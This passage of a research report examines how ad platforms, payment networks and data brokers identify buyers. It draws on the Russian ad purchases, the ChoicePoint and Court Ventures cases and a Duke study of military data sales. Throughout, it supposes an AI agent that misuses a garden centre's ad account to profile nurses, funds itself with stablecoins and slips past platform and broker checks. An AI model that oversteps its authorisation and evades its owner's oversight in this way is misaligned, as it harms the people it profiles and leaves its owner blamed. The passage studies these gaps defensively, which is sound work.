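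Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods, which gives some idea of how much prohibited advertising got through its review. Stone called the figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give the lower figure that Meta later calculated. We therefore can't treat 10% as a measured rate of fraud. Meta's managers did use it as the baseline for their targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026.

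### Removal statistics

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. These included 602 million ads and 4 million accounts associated with scams. Google also limited where or to whom another 4.8 billion ads could appear.

Google says it caught 8.3 billion bad ads and stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them. It therefore removed up to 83 million after they had started to run. The percentage excludes bad ads that Google never found, so it doesn't measure what share of all bad ads got through.

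According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, almost 13 million ads, were removed only after a report. Meta's percentage is not comparable with Google's, because an ad that nobody has reported may already have had thousands of views. Both percentages leave out the ads that the companies missed.

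Outside estimates suggest that Meta missed many scam ads. Gen Digital studied ads in the EU and UK and found that 31% of them, or about 4.5 million, linked to scams, phishing or malware, according to The Hacker News. These ads drew more than 300 million views in 23 days, or roughly 67 each, so many were probably small and disposable. Gen Digital sells security software and used its own definition of a scam link, which may be broader than Meta's.

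Removal totals are also a poor measure of progress. PPC Land noted that Google suspended 36% fewer accounts in 2025 than in 2024, when it suspended 39.2 million. Google attributes the fall to greater precision and says it made 80% fewer incorrect suspensions. That explanation is plausible, but the total could also have fallen because fewer fraudsters signed up or because Google missed more of them.

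### Cloaking

Some advertisers get past review by cloaking, which means showing the reviewing system a harmless landing page and sending real users to a different one. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would approve the ad, because nothing is wrong with the page it received. Meta bans any attempt to disguise an ad's content or landing page.

In February 2026, Meta sued Lý Văn Lâm, an advertiser based in Vietnam, for allegedly using cloaking to run a shopping scam. The ads offered discounted goods from well-known brands to people who completed a survey. People who responded reached fake websites that asked for their card details, The Hacker News reported. The goods never arrived, and the cards incurred recurring unauthorised charges.

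Cloaking has become something advertisers can buy. Propellerfish told Meta that Chinese technology firms sell tools to disguise fraudulent ads as harmless ones.

A platform is more likely to detect the deception if it visits a landing page more than once. Ahmed and colleagues' test data included several separately collected copies of some landing pages, and the system flagged an ad if any copy looked misleading. User complaints also help, because users have seen the real page.

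Cloaking is useful to advertisers whose real page would fail the review. The garden centre's agent wouldn't need to hide anything, because a paid questionnaire for nurses might well pass.

### Content and purpose

Ad review mainly looks for banned content, not for the buyer's purpose. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that identifies one of seven risk scenarios, such as illegal content or misleading marketing. The model then picks a specific violation, such as exaggerated income, and matches it to a written rule before making its decision. An ad with a harmful purpose would therefore pass if it didn't match any rule.

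This helps explain why only 23% of the 146 scams that Singapore's police reported broke Meta's rules. The others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. One type offered 80% off a designer fashion brand. Many honest shops also hold big sales, and a reviewer can't tell from the ad whether the seller intends to deliver what it promises.

In April 2025, Meta's staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. "Current policies would not flag this account!" one employee wrote. Meta says it removed the ads for other reasons.

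Google says its models now "better understand intent" and can tell a credible offer from an elaborate scam. This probably helps against scammers, who intend to break a rule Google already has. Wallace and colleagues similarly used "intent" to mean how likely an advertiser was to violate a given policy, not the advertiser's reasons for wanting to reach people.

A few rules come closer to addressing the advertiser's purpose. Google's *Advertising policies* prohibits advertisers from misrepresenting who they are or what they are selling. Meta's *Evading Enforcement* bars ads with "no clear business goals", but only if the advertiser spreads them across several accounts or pages to avoid review, so one questionnaire from one account wouldn't break that rule.

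The questionnaire would also pass the test used by Ahmed and colleagues, who told their model to call a link misleading only if the landing page was unrelated to what the ad promised. The ad for nurses offers a paid questionnaire and links to one. The ad doesn't disclose that an AI agent will read the answers, or why.

After a rejection, an advertiser can often change an ad's wording and keep its purpose. *R^3* (2026) describes a system that does this automatically for video ads. It extracts the text that broke the rules, rewrites it to comply while preserving the original meaning, and produces a corrected video. Platforms have good reason to want this, because they reject millions of ads a day and many come from honest businesses that misunderstood a rule. But the system would also help an advertiser whose purpose, rather than wording, was the problem.

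### Ads that are lawful but manipulative

An ad can exploit people's fears or troubles without containing anything false. If the hospital were about to cut jobs, the garden centre's agent could show nurses accurate news about the cuts to make them anxious, then invite them to describe their managers in the questionnaire.

Meta prohibits some kinds of manipulation, such as ads that try to make people feel bad about themselves to sell diet or health products. Ads also can't state or imply that the viewer has a certain medical condition, belongs to a trade union or is in financial difficulty. These rules would catch some crude appeals. The ad about job cuts makes no claim about the individual viewer, so it would probably pass.

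Review could also check whether an ad fits the business behind it. A garden centre, for example, rarely has a reason to question nurses about their managers, and a profile of the kind Wallace and colleagues built would contain enough information to show the mismatch. But honest businesses sometimes sponsor surveys or move into new trades, so a mismatch alone is a weak reason to reject an ad, though it does justify asking the advertiser about it.

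The platform can also compare everything an advertiser tells different groups, whereas each viewer may see only one version. In the planning dispute over the data centre, an agent might promise jobs to builders and lower taxes to pensioners, as ordinary campaigners do. Contradictory claims would be more suspicious, such as telling builders that the site would be enormous and people living nearby that it would be small.

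A platform could train a model to look for these signs even if it had few examples. Ahmed and colleagues trained one version of their system on invented misleading ads instead of real ones, and it did almost as well as the version trained on real cases. Writing the rule would be harder, because most advertising tries to influence people's feelings and reviewers would often disagree about when this becomes manipulation.

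The platform could ask the account's owner whether they meant to run a suspicious ad instead of rejecting it. Answering a needless question takes an honest owner perhaps a minute, so the platform could ask on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban. Even if only one flag in 557 were correct, asking would be worthwhile if missing a misused account did more than 556 times as much harm as bothering an honest owner. The question would have to reach the owner directly, since an agent with access to the account's messages could answer it. If an agent were acting alone, the platform would have no owner to ask.

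## What a payment reveals about the buyer

Banks and payment firms must follow know-your-customer rules, so the payment for an ad can connect it to a person the platform never checked. But the bank or payment firm that can identify the buyer usually has no information about the ad.

### One card payment, step by step

When the garden centre's owner set up the shop's ad account, they typed in a card number. The platform or its payment processor stored it, usually as a token, a substitute number that a thief can't easily use elsewhere. The platform can now take payments without involving the owner again. It typically runs the ads and then charges the card when the bill reaches a set amount or the month ends.

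The agent's $300 campaign triggers one of these charges. The platform sends the token and the amount to its processor, which passes the request to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network uses the first digits of the card number to find the issuer, the bank that gave the owner the card, and may add a fraud score. The issuer checks that the account is open, has enough credit and shows no unusual activity, then approves or refuses the charge, normally within seconds. If the charge is approved, the money follows over the next few days. The owner's statement shows the platform's name, a date and $300.

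| Party | What it knows about the buyer | What it knows about the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Legal identity, address, spending history | The platform's name, the amount and the date |
| Card network | Card number and how its holder uses it across shops | The same |
| Processor | Card number and the billing details the buyer typed in | The same, and perhaps the ad account's number |
| Platform | The name the buyer typed in, part of the card number, a risk score | Its text, audience, landing page and results |

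The name the platform holds is weak evidence of the buyer's identity, because an ordinary card payment doesn't confirm it. American card issuers can, however, tell a merchant whether the billing address matches their records.

The card issuer can't tell whether the shop's $300 bought ads for tulips or ads that question nurses about their managers. Its fraud software mostly checks for signs that a thief is using the card, so a payment to a company the shop already pays every month is very unlikely to look suspicious.

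Investigators can combine the two halves, but they usually need a subpoena or another legal order, so someone has to suspect the ad first.

### Where the identification rules stop

Ad platforms aren't banks, and neither American nor European anti-money-laundering law requires them to identify advertisers. That duty falls on the issuer and has several gaps.

Under US Treasury rules dating from 2011, a seller generally doesn't have to identify the buyer of a prepaid card that holds no more than $1,000, works only in the US, and can't send money to other users or take top-ups from outside the banking system. American bank regulators expect banks to identify the holders of reloadable cards, but not of most other prepaid cards. A card that isn't linked to anyone's name could therefore cover the $300 campaign. However, a platform can usually tell from the number that a card is prepaid, and may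 refuse it or treat the account as riskier. The EU's limits for anonymous cards are much lower, at €150 in general and €50 for an online payment.

A US law passed in 2021 required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the US. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. Banks must generally still identify a company's main owners when it becomes a customer, but investigators can't look up the owners of most American companies in a central register.

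After the 2016 election, Facebook told senators that it had "limited insight into the use of shell corporations" and that laws making company ownership more transparent would help expose deceptive advertisers.

A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation will replace many national rules on July 10, 2027. It also bars cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts. This should make the issuer's records more reliable, but it won't give the platform access to them.

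Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025 and takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, treats stablecoin issuers as financial institutions. Issuers must identify their customers and be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order. But an issuer's direct customers are mostly exchanges and other firms. The coins then pass between wallets, and the issuer may never learn who holds them.

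The EU already regulates stablecoin issuers and requires cryptocurrency firms to send the names of the payer and recipient with a transfer. No such firm is involved when both people control their own wallets and pay each other directly.

The result is that a buyer's choice of payment method largely decides what an investigator can find.

| Payment method | Who identified whom, and when | What may be missing |
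|---|---|---|
| Company card | The bank identified the company and its main owners when it became a customer | Which employee or agent is using the card now |
| Small prepaid card | Possibly nobody | The buyer's name |
| Agency credit line | The platform checked the agency before giving it credit | The client, unless the agency names it |
| Cryptocurrency | An exchange identified its own customers when they opened accounts | Anyone who later received the coins in a private wallet |

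Buyers who pay for ads with cryptocurrency mostly do so indirectly. Google's sign-up instructions don't list it as a payment method, but the resellers who rented accounts to Horwitz accepted it. The client pays the reseller, and the reseller or its supplier pays the platform. The platform sees only the second payment, so it needs the reseller's help to connect the ad to the client's wallet.

### The Russian ad purchases

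The best-documented test of what a payment trail reveals about a buyer began in June 2015, when the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online, started buying ads on Facebook. Stamos (2017), then Facebook's chief security officer, reported that it spent about $100,000 on about 3,000 ads over two years. Half the ads cost less than $3, and 99% cost less than $1,000, according to *Hard Questions* (Schrage, 2017).

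Most details of the payments come from the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*. It charged the company, two others that allegedly funded it, and 13 Russians. None of the Russians has stood trial, and prosecutors dropped the case against the two funders in 2020, so no court has tested these allegations.

Nextgov's *Tech Giants Didn’t Spot Russia Paying For 2016 Disinformation With Rubles* (2018) reported that the agency paid for some ads in roubles and gave Russian phone numbers as contact information. Facebook still suspected nothing at the time. Its advertisers mostly created a page, attached a card and ran ads on their own, and no Facebook employee dealt with the agency in person.

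Schrage, a Facebook vice president, argued that currency alone is a poor warning sign, because the overwhelming majority of advertisers who pay in roubles do nothing wrong. Ad review has the same problem, because offenders are rare there too. But Facebook could also see that the ads concerned American politics and that the pages behind them claimed to belong to Americans. Far fewer honest advertisers would match all three facts. The company's chief lawyer, Colin Stretch, conceded to senators that "there are signals we missed", The Quint reported.

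The agency also used payment methods that would have looked American. According to the indictment, from 2016 its staff used real Americans' Social Security numbers, home addresses and birth dates to open at least four accounts at a federally insured US bank and five at PayPal. For three victims, they opened a bank account and a PayPal account on the same day. They opened other PayPal accounts in the names of invented people, and obtained fake driver's licences to keep their accounts at PayPal and at cryptocurrency exchanges. They used some of the PayPal accounts to pay for Facebook ads.

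The bank had a legal duty to identify these customers. It presumably checked their details against outside records and found a match, because the details were real but belonged to other people. The disguise also worked on Facebook, since a payment from an apparently American PayPal account was unlikely to raise suspicion, as American Banker's *Mueller indictment says Russians used PayPal to buy Facebook ads* noted.

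PayPal also used bank account numbers to verify its users. The indictment lists 14 fraudulent account numbers, from six banks, that the agency's staff obtained to pass this check. In a related case, Richard Pinedo, a Californian, admitted selling hundreds of bank account numbers, many from accounts that other people had opened with stolen identities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Offense* (2018), a payment company that the document doesn't name tested whether its users owned the accounts by making small deposits and asking for the amounts. Pinedo told his customers the amounts. Google's temporary charge to an advertiser's card or bank account has the same weakness.

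Companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, allegedly also disguised the operation's funding by labelling it as payment for software and passing it through about 14 bank accounts in their affiliates' names. By September 2016 the operation's monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million, so it could easily afford stolen identities. That budget covered work aimed at Russia and other countries as well as the US, but it was still more than 12 times what Facebook found the agency had spent on ads in two years.

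### How investigators rebuilt the trail

Facebook told senators that it looked into the ads after press reports and statements by members of Congress in 2017. No bank had prompted the investigation by noticing a strange payment. Facebook used payment in roubles as one signal among several. A second, deliberately broad search also looked for weak signals, such as an American internet connection on an account set to Russian. It found another $50,000 of possibly political ads, which Stamos said didn't necessarily break any rule.

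Facebook closed the accounts it had linked to the agency, gave its findings to the authorities and announced them on September 6, 2017. The agency's staff then destroyed evidence, according to the indictment. A week after the announcement, one employee wrote to a relative that she had been busy "covering tracks together with the colleagues."

Too many other companies held copies for this to work. By February 2018 prosecutors had the accounts' opening dates, partial account numbers and associated email addresses. The indictment lists one of those addresses beside a fraudulent bank account number and also as the sender of press releases for a pro-Trump rally in New York, for which the agency had bought Facebook ads. A shared email address can tie a payment to a campaign even when every name on the account is false.

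U.S. Department of Justice officials credited Facebook, PayPal, Twitter and Oath, which then owned Yahoo, with "exceptional cooperation". Besides payment records, the evidence included the agency's internal instructions and staff emails, which the indictment quotes. An investigator who had only the payments might have traced them no further than the identity-theft victims.

The trail helped attribute the ads but didn't prevent them. Facebook's announcement came 27 months after the first purchase and ten months after the election. The people named in the indictment were mostly out of reach in Russia, and the man who went to prison was Pinedo, an American middleman. With AI agents, too, the person arrested may be someone who sold the agent an account, since the agent itself can't be arrested.

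### Payment schemes built for AI agents

Since 2025, payment companies have been designing ways for AI agents to spend their users' money. These schemes are mostly meant to show shops and banks that a human authorised a purchase.

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. One mandate covers the goods and another covers the payment.

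AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to authorize an agent's purchase. If the user is present, they see and approve the final purchase. If not, they approve limits in advance, such as a budget, and the agent later signs the final purchase with its own key. Ordinary software, not a language model, then checks that the purchase stays within those limits. The protocol treats the agent as a "potential attacker", so a language model can't run the consent screen either.

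In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what the agent bought, but they don't necessarily show who the user is. A shop or bank may accept the user's own signature, or it may rely on a list of trusted agent providers. If it relies on a list, the record may show only that a provider vouched for the request.

Mastercard developed a companion system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. It links the user to a cryptographic key, often protected by their phone or computer, and lets the card issuer, network and merchant each check what the user authorised. Google and Mastercard have contributed both systems to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer.

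Visa's programme relies more on the existing relationship between cardholder and bank. The issuer verifies the cardholder when an agent first receives a payment token, and the cardholder then approves each instruction with a passkey, usually by fingerprint or face scan. Visa says the agent gets credentials for one merchant and one amount. According to PPC Land, each token works only for one consumer, card, application and device. Visa was still developing and deploying these services when it described them, and they may not be available in every country.

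Visa also vets the agents. Approved ones receive a key for signing their requests to merchants, VentureBeat reported, so a shop can admit them and turn away unknown bots. Visa built this part, the Trusted Agent Protocol, with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, according to Payment Expert (2026). The approval covers an agent as a product, so it can't guarantee that every running copy will do what its user wants.

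An agent acting alone would struggle to join any of the card schemes, because it has no issuer to vouch for it as a cardholder and can't provide a fingerprint. It would need a person to enrol, or control of someone else's enrolled device. But it could ignore the schemes and type a card number into an ordinary web form. The schemes become a barrier only if merchants start refusing agents that don't use them.

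Stablecoin payment systems built for software are much more open to AI agents. In x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025, a program requests something from a website, the site replies with a price, and the program sends a signed payment from its wallet. The program needs neither a card nor an account with the seller. The public ledger records the two wallets, the amount and the time, but no person's name. An agent acting alone could use x402 if it had a funded wallet and the seller asked for nothing else.

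AP2 can work alongside x402, and a mandate could then record who authorised a stablecoin payment. A seller that accepts x402 without a mandate learns only that the wallet had enough money.

### A clean trail to the wrong person

The payment trail leads to the garden centre's owner whether the agent runs only the ads the owner asked for or misuses the account to question nurses. In the second case that is the wrong person, but a hospital's lawyer or a police officer would naturally start with the owner, who might find it hard to prove that they knew nothing about the ad.

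A stolen identity leaves irregularities an investigator can find, such as an account the victim never opened. Here the payment contains nothing false, so evidence that the agent acted by itself would have to come from elsewhere, such as the ad account's login history or the agent's own logs.

An AP2 mandate could help separate the owner's decision from the agent's. If the owner approved "spring plant sale, up to $300" and the agent's key signed for a different campaign, the record would show the mismatch, provided the platform had included enough detail. A line reading "$300 of advertising" would fit both campaigns.

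The mandate might also never be used, because the agent can create a campaign without making a payment itself. The platform will charge the card the owner saved when they opened the account. To confirm that the owner approves the spending, the platform would have to ask them again when a campaign began or the budget rose. Some owners would find that annoying, since they use an agent to avoid such interruptions.

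The owner could take simpler precautions, such as giving the agent a separate card with a monthly limit and asking the bank to send an alert for every charge. The limit would cap the damage, and the separate card would show which spending was the agent's. Neither precaution would reveal that the ads were about nurses instead of tulips. If the agent replaced the planned campaign with its own at the same cost, the charges would look normal.

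Unlike the garden centre's agent, an agent acting alone needs somewhere to hold funds before it can spend them. Bank accounts, and most accounts at payment firms and exchanges, must belong to a legal person. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't have to, because whoever has its secret key controls it, and software can store a key.

The agent could conceivably earn the money. According to the indictment, the Internet Research Agency's pages became so popular that merchants paid $25 to $50 for a promotional post. At those prices, six to twelve posts would fund the $300 campaign. The Russians received the payments in accounts under false names, but an agent could ask for stablecoins.

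Spending the coins on ads would be harder. The agent could buy through a reseller that takes cryptocurrency, or find an exchange or card company that would accept it as a customer, probably under somebody else's identity. Each option adds a delay and a fee, and involves a business that keeps records and might refuse the agent.

Investigators could trace the coins back through the public ledger, possibly to the merchants who had paid for the posts. Those merchants could truthfully say they had hired somebody online and never met them. A stablecoin issuer could freeze whatever was left in the wallet once ordered to, but the ads for nurses could keep running if the agent had paid the reseller in advance.

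## How data brokers vet their customers

A data broker deals with its customers directly, so it can ask who is buying and why before a sale. American law requires brokers to ask when they sell certain kinds of data, such as credit reports. For much other data, including marketing lists and location records, brokers have largely decided for themselves what to ask.

### Data that requires a lawful purpose

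The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a US law from 1970, covers "consumer reports", which include credit histories and many background checks. Lenders, insurers, employers and landlords use these reports to decide whether to accept an applicant. A company may sell one only to a buyer with a "permissible purpose", such as deciding on the person's loan application or, with their written permission, considering them for a job. The seller must require each new customer to identify itself and certify its purpose, and must make a reasonable effort to verify both.

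Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a broker's duty to establish that a buyer has a permissible purpose depends more on how buyers use the information than on how revealing it is. A broker can generally sell people's religion, estimated income and number of children as marketing data without establishing such a purpose. People-search sites, which turn public records into profiles of named individuals, often tell customers not to use the profiles for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, and on that basis treat themselves as exempt from the FCRA. In December 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing many more brokers under the FCRA, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

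### Criminals who passed as businesses

ChoicePoint, a data broker, sold Social Security numbers, credit histories and other personal information to more than 50,000 businesses. It told the public that every customer had to complete "a rigorous credentialing process". In 2005 it acknowledged that the financial records of more than 163,000 people had been compromised. The culprits had applied to become customers, and ChoicePoint had approved them.

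According to the FTC, the applications contained obvious warning signs. Applicants lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as their business addresses. Some used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. ChoicePoint also received subpoenas that alerted it to fraud going back to 2001, but it didn't tighten its approval process or start monitoring its customers.

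ChoicePoint settled the case by paying a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million in compensation. The total was about $92 for each person affected. The FTC later reported at least 800 resulting identity thefts. The settlement also required ChoicePoint, but no other broker, to verify the businesses that applied for consumer reports, visit some of their premises and audit how customers used the data. An applicant needs a working office to pass a visit, which is much harder to fake than the information on a form.

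A few years later, the Californian company Court Ventures made a similar mistake when it accepted Hieu Minh Ngo as a customer. Ngo ran an identity theft service from his home in Vietnam but posed as a private investigator. Court Ventures had a contract with another broker, US Info Search, that let each company's customers search the other's data. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014), this gave Ngo access to Social Security numbers, birth dates and other records on more than 200 million Americans.

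More than 1,300 people paid Ngo's service at least $1.9 million to look up other people's details. They made about 3.1 million queries in the 18 months to February 2013, or roughly 5,700 a day, far more than a private investigator could plausibly need.

The credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012 and kept Ngo as a customer for almost ten months, until the US Secret Service told it what he was doing. An Experian executive later told senators that the company hadn't had all the information it needed to vet Court Ventures fully before the purchase. Experian (2014) also said that Ngo had become a customer before the purchase, and that the data-sharing contract was meant to help customers find a person's address so they would know which court records to search.

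In *Pointing fingers, Thursday edition*, the privacy blogger Dissent (2014) reprinted a statement from the chief executive of US Info Search, who said the company had rejected Ngo when he applied directly. The company claimed to approve only about 20% of business applicants. It was trying to blame Experian, so its account deserves some caution. Even if its vetting was that strict, Ngo still got its data through a partner with weaker checks.

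According to the same statement, the Secret Service found Ngo by investigating large wire transfers from Singapore, which Experian had apparently never questioned. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that a judge sentenced him to 13 years in prison. Experian's data business paid $1 million in 2022 to settle with 40 attorneys general, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Announces Settlement with Court Ventures, Inc* (2022). The attorneys general had accused it of failing to warn the people affected, not of selling to Ngo, but it also agreed to strengthen its vetting.

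### What twelve brokers asked the Duke researchers

In the Duke study, Sherman and colleagues asked 12 American brokers of marketing and location data to sell them data on US military personnel. They wrote from a new email address with a deliberately vague name, said truthfully that they were doing market research, gave only their first names on calls and didn't mention the university unless a broker asked.

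| Broker | What it asked for | Price per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment through its website | Not disclosed | Rejected a card with a fraud warning on it, then stopped replying |
| 2 | Proof of being a "verified" company | None quoted | Refused |
| 3 | A sample of the planned mailing | $0.20 to $0.32 | Sold without the sample |
| 4 | An identity check by phone, unless the buyer paid by wire | $0.12 to $0.125 | Sold without the check |
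| 5 | A call, a sample mailing, a website and evidence of a real organisation | None quoted | Refused |
| 6 | A name and billing address | $0.21 to $0.25 | Sold |
| 7 | A tax form | $0.21 to $0.31 quoted | Researchers withdrew |
| 8 | A call, and later a nondisclosure agreement | None quoted | Stopped replying the first time; researchers withdrew the second time |
| 9 | A call | None quoted | Refused to identify serving personnel or sell location data around bases |
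| 10 | A call and a nondisclosure agreement | $0.05 to $0.08 quoted, $1,000 minimum | Researchers withdrew |
| 11 | A call and a nondisclosure agreement | None quoted | Researchers withdrew |
| 12 | A call | None quoted | Researchers withdrew |

In the first purchase from Broker 4, which began by email, the broker wanted to verify the buyer's identity by phone but offered to skip this if the researchers paid by wire transfer instead of credit card. After they sent the wire, the broker used its online portal to give them the names, home addresses, email addresses and mobile numbers of 5,000 active-duty military personnel. Broker 4 had stated in Vermont's public register that it had no process for checking buyers.

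A seller can lose its money if the buyer pays with a stolen card, but a wire transfer is difficult to reverse. The phone check therefore seems to have been there to protect Broker 4 from fraud rather than to protect the people in the file from a dangerous buyer, and Sherman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Ngo also paid by wire, so a broker with Broker 4's policy would presumably have let him skip the check.

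The researchers then used an address ending in ".asia" and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore to approach Broker 8 and the three brokers that had sold to them. Broker 4's salesperson complained that "we can't see your site or vet your company". The broker withheld data on income and credit but still sold 5,000 records, which included home values and interest in gambling. It also suggested that the researchers buy 100,000 records at once, since they weren't planning to contact anybody.

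Broker 6 never asked what the data was for. It sold a file on about 5,000 service members and veterans, including some it had selected for being near Fort Bragg, Quantico or another named base. The file listed their religion, net worth and credit rating, and the ages and sexes of their children. The broker delivered it within two days of payment.

Larger orders were cheaper per person. Broker 6's price list started at 20 cents each for 2,500 people and fell to one cent each for 1.5 million, or $15,000 in total.

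The researchers' wire transfers identified Duke University, and their forms gave its address, which Broker 4 asked them to confirm. This link to a well-known university may have reassured brokers that noticed it, an advantage that an unknown buyer would lack. The two brokers that refused the researchers for lacking a verifiable organisation did so before any payment, so they may never have learned about the link.

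Even so, the refusals made little difference, because the researchers could buy similar data elsewhere, as Ngo had. Strict vetting by one broker protects only the data that buyers can't get from its less strict competitors.

### Location data and free samples

Location brokers can be more cautious about places than about people. Broker 9 said it wouldn't sell location data around military bases, schools, government buildings, hospitals or abortion clinics, but couldn't say how wide an area it excluded. Broker 8 explained that the home location of a person's phone would make it easy to work out where they lived, even on a base. Both companies called their data anonymous because it identified each phone by a code instead of its owner's name.

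Some location data is free. In 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk reported that an American broker had given them 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany as a free sample. Samples help customers judge the quality of the data before they pay, but they may contain what a dishonest customer wants, and they leave no payment for investigators to trace.

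### Which rules make the seller check the buyer

Since the Duke study, US authorities have introduced several rules for data brokers, most of which limit where data can go or what it can contain.

| Rule | What the seller must find out about the buyer | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| FCRA | Identity and purpose | Who may receive consumer reports |
| 2024 law on foreign adversaries | Whether one of four countries controls the buyer | The destination of sensitive data |
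| Justice Department rule of 2025 | Whether the buyer is foreign or has ties to one of six countries | The destination of government-related data and large sets of sensitive data |
| FTC orders against location brokers | No general identity check among the main terms | Data about visits to sensitive places |
| California's registration and deletion rules | Nothing | Whose data brokers may keep and sell |
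| EU data protection law | Usually enough to justify sharing the data | Any use or sale of personal data without a legal ground |

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, passed in 2024, bans data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any entity they control. Sensitive data includes health records, precise location and membership of the armed forces, according to a warning letter from the FTC (2026). The FTC sent such letters to 13 brokers in February 2026 (Wiley, *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation.

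The Justice Department's rule, which took effect in April 2025, bars American companies from knowingly selling large sets of sensitive data to listed countries, or to companies and people with certain ties to them. It adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025) defines "knowingly" to include cases in which the seller should have known. A broker that turns down a forbidden sale must report it within 14 days. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

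The threshold for a large set is 1,000 devices for precise location data, 10,000 people for health or financial data and 100,000 people for certain linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number. Names linked only to contact details, such as addresses or phone numbers, don't count as sensitive data. No minimum applies to sensitive data that the seller markets as being about current or recent government employees, including military personnel.

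The rule would still let a broker sell to the Duke researchers if they really had been a Singaporean company. If the file held sensitive data, the contract would have to forbid them to resell it to any of the six countries, and the broker would have to take reasonable steps to check whether they complied. Sales between Americans are generally exempt, according to the Department of Justice's answers to common questions. So a foreign buyer that convincingly poses as an American company, as Ngo might have tried to do, may never face the extra questions.

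For employment, investment and supplier agreements with parties from the six countries, the rule explicitly requires companies to verify and record the other party's identity and how it will use the data. This requirement doesn't cover ordinary data sales, presumably because the rule bans sales to those parties outright.

The FTC has dealt with location brokers one at a time. In January 2025, it ordered Gravy Analytics to stop selling data about visits to sensitive places, with narrow exceptions, and to keep its location data from revealing where people live, according to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* (2025). Kochava, a broker that allegedly sold location data from hundreds of millions of devices, accepted a similar order in May 2026. The order requires Kochava to check that its suppliers obtained people's consent, according to the National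 Law Review's *FTC Bars Kochava from Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026).

The main terms of Kochava's order don't require an equivalent check on its customers, but Kochava must report customers that break their contracts by misusing location data. It must also give people a way to ask who received their data, so it has to keep track of its buyers. These duties last ten years, half as long as in comparable earlier orders, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

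Phone companies have also sold access to their customers' locations. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in favour of the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for doing so, Techdirt reported.

California focuses on the people whose data is sold. Its deletion platform, which opened on January 1, 2026, lets residents send one request to every registered broker, and brokers had to start acting on the requests in August. At the start of the year, the regulator settled with two companies that had allegedly failed to register, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). It later settled with an Iowa broker that had allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*. Broker 6 asked the Duke team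 for less information than the Iowa broker allegedly demanded before selling the team data on thousands of people.

A nurse who uses the platform should eventually disappear from brokers' marketing files, which protects her even from buyers that would pass any vetting. But only California residents can use it, and she has to know it exists.

Vermont, whose register showed that Broker 4 didn't check its buyers, expanded its data broker law in June 2026. The amendments add consumer rights, breach notices and further registration requirements (American Legal Blogger, *Vermont Enacts Significant Amendments to Data Broker Legislation*, 2026), and take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sheppard Mullin, *Vermont Amends Data Broker Law*). Collecting data directly from people will no longer exempt a company from the definition of a data broker if those people never meant to deal with the company (Vermont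 Legislature, *H.211*, 2026).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including data brokers. A broker needs a legal ground for passing someone's data to a buyer, often consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. The broker can hardly weigh these interests without knowing what the buyer wants the data for. The buyer must normally tell people within a month that it has their data and where the data came from. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that people can generally find out exactly who received their data.

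Under these rules, secretly buying a file would be illegal almost anywhere in the EU. But the German reporters still received their free sample, so a buyer's chances depend heavily on whether brokers, including those outside the EU, follow the rules.

### What an AI agent would meet

An AI agent may be able to buy a small file of personal data without speaking to anyone. In May, the payments company xpay (2026) assessed whether agents could buy from People Data Labs, which sells profiles of individuals. It found that prices were public, a self-service plan was available, and only the largest customers needed a sales call. According to its summary of the prices, the first 100 records each month were free, and the cheapest paid plan cost $98 for 350 records, or about 28 cents each.

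The garden centre's agent could buy three months of that plan with its $300. A few hundred records might cover many of the nurses at one hospital, so the agent wouldn't need the thousands of names the Duke team had to buy. It would probably get job histories and contact details, but not credit ratings or religion.

ContactOut, which sells contact details, has self-service plans for $25 and $49 but requires buyers to contact its sales staff for team or software access, according to xpay (2026).

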